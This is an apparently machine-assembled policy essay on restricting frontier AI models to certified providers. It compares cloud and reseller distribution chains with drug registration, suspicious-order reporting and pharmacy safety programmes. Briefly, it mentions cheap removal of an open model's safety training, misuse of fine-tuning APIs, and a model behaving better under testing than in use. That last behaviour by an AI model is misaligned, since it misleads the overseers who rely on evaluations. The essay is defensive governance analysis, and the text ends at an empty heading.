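# Restricting powerful AI to certified providers: how controlled distribution would work and what it would cost

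## How AI models reach users, and where access can be controlled

Certified access is a proposed form of regulation for the most capable AI models. The law would list certain models as restricted, and only companies that had met a set standard could offer them to customers, much as only licensed pharmacies may dispense certain drugs. Proposals differ on who should hold the certificate and which models to cover, but all of them rely on the fact that most users of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) never possess a copy of it. Instead, they send requests to computers run by someone else, who can refuse those requests.

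Supporters want restriction to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons and theft of the models themselves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that malicious actors, some linked to states, already use AI tools in cyber operations. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of model theft as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model.

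### Weights, inference and APIs

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on a very large body of examples. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights, however, are files that are cheap to copy, and anyone with a copy and powerful enough computers can run the model.

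Running a trained model is called inference. The computer combines the user's text with the model's weights to produce an answer. A person can use the model through a website or a phone app. A company that wants the model inside its own software uses an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another over the internet. Either way, text travels to and from the computer running the model, but the weights stay there.

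### One request along the chain

A claims clerk at an insurance company might ask an AI assistant to summarise a file. The assistant runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, and the insurer buys access to it from a reseller. The reseller buys that access through its account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which rents out models through a service called Bedrock. The clerk's request goes from the insurer's software to the reseller's servers and then to Bedrock, where the model produces the summary. The summary returns by the same route.

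Anthropic trained the model but does not run it in this arrangement. According to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's technical documentation, Bedrock copies each developer's model software into accounts that the developer cannot access. The developer therefore cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts.

AWS knows the reseller, which opened the account and pays the bill. It also requires customers to submit a one-time usage form before they first use an Anthropic model (*Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models*, 2025). But the reseller fills in that form, and the insurer and its clerk need not appear anywhere in AWS's records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls that operate when a model is in use, reports that the large providers can all tie a request to an account. This falls short of a full know-your-customer check,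 which establishes who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for.

| Link | Holds the weights? | Whom it knows | Whom it can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | Yes | The host, and customers only so far as the host passes on details | Everyone, by asking the host |
| Cloud host (AWS) | Yes, its own copy | The reseller | Any account holder |
| Reseller | No | The insurer | The insurer |
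| Business customer (the insurer) | No | The clerk | The clerk |
| End user (the clerk) | No | – | – |

Resellers are the weak point for anyone trying to see who is using a model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines unofficial resellers, which it calls shadow APIs. These services promise frontier models without the developers' regional limits, and the developer does not know who buys access through them. The researchers audited three of the services and found that their outputs often differed from those of the official APIs. Some endpoints also had technical fingerprints consistent with a false claim about which model was answering, so customers may not know which model they are using.

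Providers can cut off service more easily than they can identify their customers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, when automated checks flag possible misuse, AWS may ask the account holder to explain, and may suspend the account if the customer does not answer or will not comply. A model's developer can cut off many more users at once. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to both models, citing a US government export control directive. Revoking everyone's access required no knowledge of individual customers, but revoking it only for AWS's foreign customers would have required a good deal.

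One company may bill customers for a model while another runs it. Claude also runs in Microsoft's cloud, where Microsoft handles login and billing while Anthropic operates the inference and processes the data. But Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models in the same cloud, InfoQ (2026) reported. AWS customers can also use a service that Anthropic runs, with AWS handling login and billing. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* distinguishes this service from Bedrock by who operates it and which features it has. A law that certified "the provider" without defining the term would apply to different companies depending on the arrangement.

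The company that holds the logs can change even if the rest of the distribution arrangement stays the same. Logs matter because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. When Fable 5 first appeared on Bedrock, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days. AWS later took over this task. Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the material for up to 30 days, does any human review itself and shares none of it with Anthropic. Anthropic has since announced another arrangement, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's automated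 systems search them for signs of misuse.

### From internal use to open weights

A developer can also bypass this chain by keeping a model to itself or publishing the weights for anyone to download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale. As release becomes more open, the developer gradually loses the ability to log use, update the model and revoke access.

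| Form of release | What outsiders get | Logging | Updating | Revoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Kept | Kept | Not needed |
| Limited release through a hosted service | Use by chosen partners | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Hosted app | Use through the developer's website or app | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Developer's API | Use inside customers' software | Covers requests, often not the person behind them | Kept | Kept for customers; they control their own users |
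| API with fine-tuning | The same, plus further training of the model on the developer's computers | As for the API | Harder, since customers' variants may have lost safeguards | Kept |
| API of a cloud host with its own copy | Use through the host | Passes to the host | Needs the host | Needs the host |
| Open weights | The files | Lost | Developer can offer a new version, not impose it | Lost |
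| Fully open | The files, training data and code | Lost | As for open weights | Lost, and others can repeat the training |

A developer's control over a model drops sharply once users can download it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model altogether. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. Sites that distribute open-weight models, such as Hugging Face, can take a model down, which stops many casual misusers, but determined ones can still find a copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere.

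Users can also cheaply remove the safeguards inside an open-weight model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of one such model, Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers have done something similar to a closed model through its fine-tuning API, but in that case the provider can detect the attack and revoke access to the altered version.

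Being free to download a model doesn't mean being able to use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which concerns whether a component is available and to whom, from access, which also depends on resources and on how usable the system is. Someone without the hardware to run a large open-weight model has to rent it from a host, which can keep logs and close accounts. But if one host turns a customer away, the customer can take the same files to another.

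### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes the best-known case for keeping powerful models behind an interface. Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled service without giving them what they would need to copy or alter it. Shevlane starts from the idea that a model's weights are both information, which people can inspect and share, and a tool. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information, which Shevlane compares to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

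Publishing only part of the information does not achieve the same thing. Shevlane argues that when a technology has both good and bad uses, no amount of knowledge permits only the good ones, because users either know too little to make it work or enough to make it do anything. Researchers at Microsoft ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs were often offensive. They published the model but held back the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, while everyone else could not run it at all. A developer also cannot take back published information or stop recipients from passing it on.

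Hosted use avoids these difficulties because the developer stays involved. Shevlane's main example is OpenAI's early service for its GPT-3 language models. OpenAI sorted uses into those it generally allowed, those it banned (such as spam) and those it would judge case by case. It could watch for violations, block offenders and change the rules later. Shevlane also considered ways to lock a copy on the user's own machine, including licence keys, encrypted weights and networks that stop working properly if retrained. These are likely to be less secure, and the developer still cannot see what the user is doing. Hosted access was still emerging when Shevlane wrote, but it is now the usual way to reach closed frontier models.

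A hosted model's capabilities can still leak, because a customer can train a new model on its outputs, a technique known as distillation. Shevlane suggests query quotas to limit this, which would slow a single account but do less against someone who opens many accounts.

Shevlane also addresses the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI developers. Shevlane argues that open release does not really share that power, because it gives each user the freedom to use the technology but no say in how others use it. This is true, but a user whom a developer has refused might reasonably prefer that freedom. Shevlane's more practical answer is that governments could set the terms of access, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors.

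### What certified access means

Certified access puts that suggestion into law. A public authority, or a body acting for it, decides which models are restricted, and companies need a certificate to offer them legally. Companies earn the certificate by meeting a standard, and they take on duties about whom they serve and how they watch for misuse. Hosts can already refuse customers, but certification requires them to refuse some. A company that fails in its duties loses its certificate.

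Toh and Jain propose a similar scheme. They observe that existing safety frameworks and laws mostly cover what developers should do as models grow more capable, and barely address who else may have the capability. Under their scheme, which they want regulators to administer, small teaching models would stay open to all. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, through hosted services or similar agreements with identity checks, logs and revocable access. The scheme classifies models and vets their users, while certification would vet the companies that supply the models to those users. A working system would probably need to do both.

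Certified access is different from approval of a model before release, though people often confuse the two. Approval means testing a model and deciding whether it may go on the market. It doesn't settle who may sell the model afterwards, or to whom. Certification applies to the seller and lasts only as long as the seller keeps to the standard. A government could adopt either without the other, just as licensing a drug and licensing a pharmacy are separate decisions. Approval on its own is also a weak control over open weights because, as Toh and Jain stress, testing the original model provides little information about the versions that other people make from it.

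When a developer chooses its own customers, the result can look much like a legal restriction from outside. In April 2026 AWS offered Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most advanced model, only to organisations on an allow-list (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). Anthropic was still limiting access in November 2026, when *Covered Models*, its list of models that need extra safeguards, showed Claude Fable 5.2 on general release and Claude Mythos 5.2 open only to approved partners. The June versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were the same underlying model, with additional safeguards on Fable. Partners for the August version of Mythos worked in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). These limits are company policy, so Anthropic can change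 them when it likes, and they don't bind a competitor with an equally capable model.

Controls on chip sales apply earlier, to the hardware used to train and run models. A company that cannot buy the chips may still be able to use a frontier model through an API. Running a closed model also requires its weights, however many chips a company has. Customer checks also differ. Ansari points out that checks on computing power for training typically deal with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs. A company that serves a finished model receives a very high volume of small requests, many from other software, and a certified provider would have to check customers under those conditions.

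## How drug distribution is controlled, and what carries over to AI

Certified access would license the companies that supply a model to customers, much as American drug law has licensed drug suppliers for more than fifty years. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers the companies and professionals that make, ship, prescribe or dispense controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioids and amphetamines that people may misuse or come to depend on. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines for sale and can limit an unusually dangerous one to pharmacies enrolled in a safety programme. Auditors and medical researchers have measured some of the results of both systems, and those results are mixed.

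### Registration and schedules

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 set up a closed system, in which a drug should pass only between registered handlers until it reaches the patient. Under the U.S. Code, manufacturers and distributors must register every year, while pharmacies and doctors must renew at least every three years. A company needs a separate registration for each principal site where it handles the drugs. It cannot transfer a registration without the government's written consent, and inspectors may visit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration of Manufacturers, Distributors, and Dispensers of Controlled Substances* sets the fees at $3,699 a year for a manufacturer, $1,850 a year for a distributor, and $888 every three years for a pharmacy or doctor.

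Drug law lets some parties hold controlled drugs without registering, including a registrant's employees, carriers, warehouses and patients. An AI law would need to handle such exemptions carefully, because a rule about possession would not cover resellers of AI access, who never hold the model's weights. Drug law is stricter about internet sales. Only a registered pharmacy can obtain the extra authorisation to dispense controlled drugs online, and anyone else who acts as an online pharmacy is breaking the law. An AI law could similarly cover resellers if it applied to anyone who offers the model to customers, as well as anyone who stores it.

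The rules are stricter for some drugs than for others. The Act sorts substances into five schedules according to their medical use, their potential for abuse and their safety or risk of dependence (Congressional Research Service, 2012). Pharmacies cannot dispense Schedule I drugs, such as heroin, and researchers need an approved protocol to study them. Doctors can prescribe Schedule II drugs, such as oxycodone and amphetamine, under tight controls. Manufacturers and distributors must keep drugs from these two schedules in a safe or a vault, and the walls of a modern vault must be at least eight inches of reinforced concrete. They can keep drugs from Schedules III to V in a locked steel-mesh cage with an alarm. The government also sets production quotas for each class of substance in Schedules I and II (DEA, 2025).

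Drugs can move to stricter or less strict schedules. In August 2026 the DEA temporarily placed an opioid, O-desmethyltramadol, in Schedule I, the strictest, and proposed moving three insomnia drugs from Schedule IV to the less strict Schedule V. When a drug moves to a stricter schedule, companies that hold it must strengthen their security to match. A law that put AI models into tiers would also need to allow moves in both directions, and make them faster, because a leading model may be ordinary a year later.

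Registration does little unless someone checks the applications. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026) describes how the agency struggles to check them. The DEA received more than 2.1 million applications and renewals in three fiscal years, and its computer system approved about 1.5 million of the renewals with no further review by staff. Officials could not find any risk assessment from when the agency adopted automatic approval. The auditors then checked 300 registered practitioners and found that all but three had a current state licence. Eight had arrests and periods of probation on their state records. The rules required DEA staff to refer these eight for investigation, but they had referred only two. The auditors chose the sample by judgement, so it cannot be used to estimate an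 error rate for the whole register.

After registration, practitioners receive little routine oversight. In April 2025, the DEA had fewer than 700 investigators for more than 1.9 million medical practitioners, and it generally investigated them only after a complaint or a tip. An AI regulator could oversee providers more easily, since few companies can host a frontier model and inspectors could visit all of them. Oversight of customers would likely be closer to the DEA's oversight of practitioners. A large cloud provider that had to vet every business account each year would probably automate the renewals.

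### Orders, records and refusals

A shipment of oxycodone creates records at several points. A pharmacy must order oxycodone, like any Schedule II drug, on an official form (described in the American Hospital Association's *DEA to begin requiring single-sheet form to order controlled substances*) or its electronic equivalent. A distributor that does not already know whether the buyer is registered must make a good-faith inquiry. Proposals for know-your-customer checks on cloud customers, such as *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), involve a similar inquiry. The distributor later reports the sale to ARCOS, a DEA database that covers every purchase, sale, loss and return of the most tightly controlled drugs. A distributor that discovers a theft or significant loss must notify the DEA in writing within one business day.

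Distributors must also run a system that flags suspicious orders, and they must report these orders to the DEA. Suspicious orders are those that are unusual in size or frequency or that depart substantially from the normal pattern. In training slides for companies, the DEA (2025) lists further warning signs, such as a customer that buys from many distributors or ignores questions about compliance.

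A distributor can't tell from its own sales records that a pharmacy is splitting its orders among several suppliers. At the industry's request, the DEA therefore offers a lookup tool that shows how many suppliers a pharmacy has used over six months and how much it ordered in total. Certified AI providers would have the same problem, because a customer could split a suspicious project between three cloud companies and each would see only a small, ordinary-looking part. But the DEA's tool doesn't cover purchases by other distributors, and the equivalent gap in AI would be purchases by resellers.

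The pharmacist is the last check before a drug reaches the patient. A prescription is valid only if a practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. The prescriber carries the main responsibility, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose of issue of prescription* places a "corresponding responsibility" on the pharmacist. A pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription faces the same penalties as the prescriber. The DEA's warning signs for pharmacists include insured patients who pay cash and several patients from one clinic who arrive together with similar prescriptions.

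### The opioid crisis

The regulation that requires distributors to report suspicious orders dates from 1971, so it was in force throughout the rise in prescription opioid use. In findings printed with the U.S. Code, Congress noted that unintentional overdose deaths involving prescription opioids increased by 114 percent between 2001 and 2005. Companies reported to the DEA that they shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 to 2012, and the DEA had these figures while the shipments were still going on.

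*Area of Government Interest*, a chapter in a legal reference work, describes how governments later took enforcement action against the companies and reached settlements with them, mainly over failures to monitor suspicious orders. In 2022 the three largest distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, finalised an agreement to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to state and local governments, without admitting wrongdoing.

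Registration may still have helped. Nobody can know how many people would have died if anyone could have sold opioids, and illegally made drugs caused much of the later rise in overdose deaths. But the system failed to stop a very large oversupply, and two of the likely reasons would also apply to AI. First, distributors made money on the orders they were supposed to question, just as a cloud provider earns more from its heaviest users. Second, reports went to the nearest DEA field office rather than to a central database. Congress didn't order one until 2018, when it also required the government to share the information with the states.

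The closed system of registered handlers ends when a pharmacy gives a drug to a patient. Congress observed in 2010 that teenagers often found prescription drugs in their own homes. Diversion, the passing of a controlled good to someone without approval, can therefore happen even when every licensed company has followed the rules. With AI, an approved customer could similarly lend a login to an outsider.

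### Tracing packages

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 deals with a different problem, counterfeit and stolen medicines. It covers most prescription drugs, whether or not they are controlled substances. Manufacturers must mark each package with a product code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies may trade only with authorised partners, and they exchange electronic records of each sale. A pharmacy can then check whether a suspect package's serial number is genuine and who has handled the package. Congress gave the industry ten years to build the full system, and the FDA then allowed more time.

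AI customers have some reason to want proof of which model they are using. Researchers who audited unofficial resellers of frontier models found signs that some were not serving the model they advertised, which is roughly the same problem as counterfeit pills. A certified host could cryptographically sign its responses so that a customer several steps down the supply chain could confirm which host and model produced them. This would protect honest buyers but do little to stop those who know the source is illicit and don't mind.

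### Certified pharmacies: isotretinoin and clozapine

The closest precedent for certified AI providers is a type of FDA safety programme called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). Under the strictest of these, only certified pharmacies may dispense the drug. The best-studied example is iPLEDGE, which began in 2006 for isotretinoin, an acne medicine that causes severe birth defects. Its predecessor, SMART, had limited success, according to *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?*, so the FDA asked manufacturers for a more rigorous programme.

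In the original design, wholesalers, pharmacies, prescribers and patients all had to enrol in one database. A woman who could become pregnant needed two negative pregnancy tests before starting the drug and another every month. *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex* describes a monthly routine in which the doctor confirmed the test, the counselling and two methods of contraception, and the patient then confirmed her methods within the same seven-day window. The pharmacist could get authorisation to dispense that month's supply only after both confirmations.

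*The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, by Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, compared iPLEDGE with the earlier SMART programme among patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider. The study covered 9,912 courses of treatment in California between March 2004 and February 2008, according to *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy*. Fetal exposures fell from 3.11 per 1,000 courses under SMART to 2.67 under iPLEDGE, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .69). The estimate was very imprecise because there were only 29 exposures, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 64 percent reduction in risk to a 61 percent increase. The study found no good evidence that iPLEDGE reduced fetal exposure more than SMART did, but it can't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

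National counts look more encouraging. The Harvard Gazette (2019) describes an analysis of reports to the FDA in which pregnancies peaked at 768 in 2006 and settled at between 218 and 310 a year after 2011. Part of the fall may reflect less use of the drug, because prescriptions declined after iPLEDGE began. But the pregnancy rate also fell, from a peak of 0.65 percent in the first year to between 0.3 and 0.5 percent a year afterwards, according to *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment*. Neither set of figures has a comparison group, so something other than the programme could have caused the improvement.

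Canada's pregnancy prevention programme for isotretinoin was voluntary, so it offers a rough comparison. Researchers there found between 186 and 367 pregnancies during 102,308 courses of treatment, depending on how they defined a pregnancy, according to *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*. That is 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000 courses, a range that includes the Kaiser figure under iPLEDGE. The populations and methods differed, so this doesn't show that the voluntary programme worked as well as the American one, but it does make it less likely that the American one worked much better.

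The manufacturers defend the programme by citing pregnancies it detected before exposure to the drug. Their industry group counted at least 516 of these in the programme's first sixteen years, according to IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023). This is a real benefit, and the count leaves out any pregnancies that the counselling prevented. By comparison, more than 4,600 pregnancies during isotretinoin treatment were reported between 2006 and 2017. In an editorial reported by ConsultantLive, the dermatologist Arielle Nagler argued that a drop in pregnancies is not necessarily a success if women who could become pregnant are having trouble getting the drug.

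The FDA (2025) ended the restricted programme for clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia, on 13 June 2025, even though the drug can still cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients had been required to enrol, and pharmacists had to check patients' eligibility, including their blood monitoring, before dispensing. The agency had reviewed 20 years of data from several health systems and concluded that prescribers now understood the danger far better than when the drug was approved in 1989. It still recommends the blood tests, but decided that the label and a patient guide were enough without the central paperwork. Patients and carers had also told its advisers that the programme sometimes got in the way of treatment.

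The FDA could relax its restrictions because doctors had learned to manage the risk themselves. Customers of a restricted AI model may learn to do the same, but those who intend harm will not, so a regulator would need another reason to lift the restriction. That reason might be better safeguards or better defences against the harms the model makes possible. The law would need regular review, since providers that have paid for a certificate may not want the restriction to end.

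### AI counterparts

Most of the drug controls have a plausible counterpart for hosted models, though some would do a different job.

| Drug control | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of handlers at each site | A certificate for each company, and perhaps each data centre, that serves a restricted model | Far fewer sites to inspect, but resellers need their own rule |
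| Five schedules | Tiers of models, with stricter duties for more dangerous capabilities | Capabilities are hard to measure and soon out of date |
| Production quotas | Limits on how much each customer can use | A few requests may be enough to do harm |
| Vaults and theft reports | Security for the weights and prompt reports of a breach | A thief can copy a file without removing it |
| Order forms and ARCOS reports | Records of who bought access, including through resellers | Logs can also cover what the customer did |
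| Suspicious-order reports | Reports of unusual accounts or requests, pooled across providers | No settled idea of what a normal order looks like |
| The pharmacist's duty to refuse | The provider's duty to refuse a customer or a request | No prescriber has assessed the need first |
| Package tracing | Signed responses that identify the host and the model | Tracks a service and not an object |
| REMS authorisation before each supply | Approval for named customers that lapses unless renewed | The provider can check conduct directly |

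### Where AI differs from drugs

Drug controls depend on counting. A distributor's opening stock plus its purchases should equal its sales, losses and remaining stock, so a missing crate of pills shows up in its records. The crate also holds a limited number of pills, and each can be taken only once. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can make as many further copies as he likes. Stocktaking would miss the theft, and a rule that a company must report a loss within one day of discovering it helps only if the company discovers it. Weight security has to rely on monitoring who reads the files and how much data leaves the data center.

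Access to a hosted model is more like a supply of pills, because the provider sells it by the unit, each request uses computing time, and a quota can limit the total. But customers keep the outputs and can use them to train their own models, whereas patients can't use a pill to make more of the drug.

A drug also comes with a list of approved uses and doses. Doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, but a pharmacist still has a good idea of what a normal prescription looks like, and the DEA's warning signs depend on that knowledge. A general-purpose model has no such list. People might use the same model to draft a contract or to search software for security holes. A security firm testing a client's network may send almost the same requests as a criminal attacking it. Providers can still look for odd behaviour by comparing an account with its own past or with similar customers, but they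 should expect more false alarms than a pharmacist would.

The lack of a prescriber may be the most serious gap. When a pharmacist receives a prescription, a doctor has already examined the patient and decided, with a professional licence at stake, that the patient needs the drug. The pharmacist has a corresponding responsibility, but the doctor remains responsible too. An AI provider has to judge the customer's need by itself, usually from what the customer says, and it loses a sale if it refuses.

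Someone else could take on part of the prescriber's role. *The AI Driver's Licence* proposes that users of advanced AI should need a licence. This could keep out people who haven't bothered to qualify, but it would certify a user's competence rather than their intentions. Training requirements can also be poorly checked. Since 2023 most practitioners registering with the DEA have had to complete eight hours of training on substance use disorders, which they confirm by ticking a box. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that nobody asks for evidence unless an investigation begins. For the most dangerous capabilities, an employer or research institution could instead vouch for a named person and a particular project, and lose its own access if it vouched carelessly. That would be closer to a prescription, though it would favour people who already work for a recognised institution.

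An AI provider can monitor how its product is used much better than a pharmacist can. Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* compares exporting chips with offering cloud access to them. A chip seller controls only the first sale and has no oversight of later transfers, while a cloud provider can restrict access by country if it checks its end users well enough. Pills and hosted models differ in the same way. The pharmacist in the isotretinoin programme could see that a patient had confirmed two methods of contraception but not whether she used them, whereas an AI provider can examine a user's requests and stop serving the account within minutes.

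*Governing Through the Cloud* builds on this position. It argues that cloud companies should have legal duties as intermediaries in AI regulation, including securing AI systems and keeping records. This would require more surveillance than drug law ever has. Pharmacists don't monitor patients at home, and many businesses would object to a cloud company reading their requests. The provider also loses its advantage as soon as a customer obtains the weights.

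### FDA-style approval and its critics

Public comparisons between AI and drugs have usually been about approval rather than pharmacies. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published by openparliament.ca, Yoshua Bengio agreed that drug regulation was a fair parallel and added bridges, trains and meat processing. In each case, companies must show that their products won't cause harm. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined the parallel more closely with Carson Ezell.

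Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that approval works for drugs because several conditions hold. Each drug is a particular molecule, so the regulator can identify it, along with the firm responsible for it. Scientists know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely they are. Companies find it hard to develop or sell a new drug in secret. The regulator can keep track of the firms because there are few enough of them, and doctors and other professionals support its work. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets all these conditions yet.

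Some of their objections concern approval only. Nobody has a settled list of the harms a frontier model might cause, or knows how likely each one is. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, is biased towards scenarios that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in use. A certification scheme depends less on these predictions, because the provider keeps watching the model after release. But someone still has to decide which models are dangerous enough to restrict, and that decision relies on much the same tests.

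Drug companies often promise further studies as part of an approval. They made 85 such commitments for drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26. An AI regulator that issued certificates in return for promised improvements might also find that many of the promises went unfulfilled. It would have more leverage if the certificate expired every year, as a drug manufacturer's registration does.

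Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI models. The United States took decades to develop drug approval. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, review before sale followed in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became compulsory in 1962. Regulators might similarly learn from lighter AI rules how to write stricter ones. Carpenter (2024) suggested in an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that AI rules may also be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. Certification could be a lighter first step, since it doesn't require deciding whether a model is safe. Carpenter and Ezell themselves raise the obvious objection that the worst risks from AI may leave no time to learn from mistakes.

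Some of their other objections bear directly on distribution. Companies along the chain can alter a model after its developer has tested it, by training it further or connecting it to other software. The regulator may then be unsure whether the altered model is still the same product. Certification handles this better than approval does, as long as the altered version stays on the provider's computers and the provider's duties still cover it.

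Theft is harder to deal with. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an abandoned drug poses little danger, while an unreleased model is still worth stealing. A regulator that looked only at companies selling to the public would miss a developer that kept a dangerous model for internal use and guarded it badly.

They also warn that developers and computing infrastructure may move to countries with looser rules, and they think international agreement matters far more for AI than for medicines. Customers can use a foreign AI service over the internet, whereas smuggled medicines have to get past customs. Domestic certification would not bind foreign providers, although a government could forbid its own companies to buy from them.

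Carpenter and Ezell note that the organisations that deploy models are often not the ones that build them. Where deployers make decisions that affect safety, regulators may want to approve the deployers' work, either instead of the developers' work or as well. This approach is close to certified access. But deployers may have less expertise, smaller budgets and no access to the developer's confidential information about the model. A cloud company could hold the certificate for a model whose weaknesses only its developer understands, unless the law made the developer share its test results or obtain a certificate too.

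## Choosing whom to certify

The insurance clerk's request passed through a reseller and a cloud host on its way to the model. The law could require a certificate from either of those companies, from the model's developer, or from the insurer. Proposals since 2023 include almost all of these options. The older ones were mostly designed to control who can train a powerful model, so their rules need changing before they can control who uses one.

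### Checks on customers who rent chips

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim would make compute providers, the companies that rent out chips for training and running AI models, responsible for checking their customers. Their 2023 proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrows from banking law, which requires banks to verify their customers and report suspicious ones. A customer would have to pass checks before using more than a set amount of computing to train a model. Egan and Heim suggest starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models at the time. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so only a handful of models would have reached the threshold.

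Most customers above the threshold would need to pass the provider's checks but not obtain a government licence. The provider would run a full know-your-customer check and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile from the government. A new unit in the US Commerce Department would run the scheme. Providers would track each customer's total computing use, with warnings at perhaps 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off any customer that reached it without passing the checks. The government could also order a provider to stop serving a customer. Foreign organisations on the Entity List, which names those subject to special export restrictions, would need an export licence to rent computing above the threshold.

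Providers that neglected the checks would face penalties. Egan and Heim take this lesson from American banks, which mostly failed to file the required reports between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce the rule. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then sharply increased reporting, but also increased evasion by customers.

The scheme covers only training. Egan and Heim leave inference for later work, so a customer that used a finished model to plan cyberattacks would never come near the threshold.

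*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim wrote with Egan and six others in 2024, extends the idea to the large-scale deployment of models. It gives compute providers four roles. As securers, they protect model weights and other secrets from theft. As record keepers, they store information about their customers and their customers' computing use. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and claims, such as a claim that a job is inference rather than training. As enforcers, they limit or refuse service to customers who break the rules.

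Under this plan, an AI company would still get any approval it needed from the government. The compute provider would check for the approval before supplying the chips, and could refuse to run an unlicensed model. The regulator would then not have to rely on AI companies to report their own violations. Heim and colleagues suggest that the compute providers may need licences too, much as water companies do in some countries.

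Heim and colleagues judged most of this feasible with the tools that providers had in 2024. A provider could usually tell a large training job from large-scale inference by looking at the number of chips, the traffic between them and the power they drew. It could not check which data a customer had trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without looking at private code or data. Heim and colleagues hope that special hardware will eventually let customers prove such things without revealing anything else.

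Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider leaves out services that sell access to ready-made models, the business that certified access would regulate. They note that the four roles could still help there, and cutting off a single model would be easier. They rated that as not yet possible for companies that only rent out chips, because those companies can't see which model a customer is running. AWS itself runs the models on Bedrock, so it can withdraw one from every customer while leaving the others available.

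Some later work still concentrates on training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chip registries, customer checks and limits built into the hardware to stop training runs above a threshold anywhere in the world. If this worked, it would prevent some restricted models from being created, but it would not settle who should have access to existing ones.

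### Licences for data centres and applications

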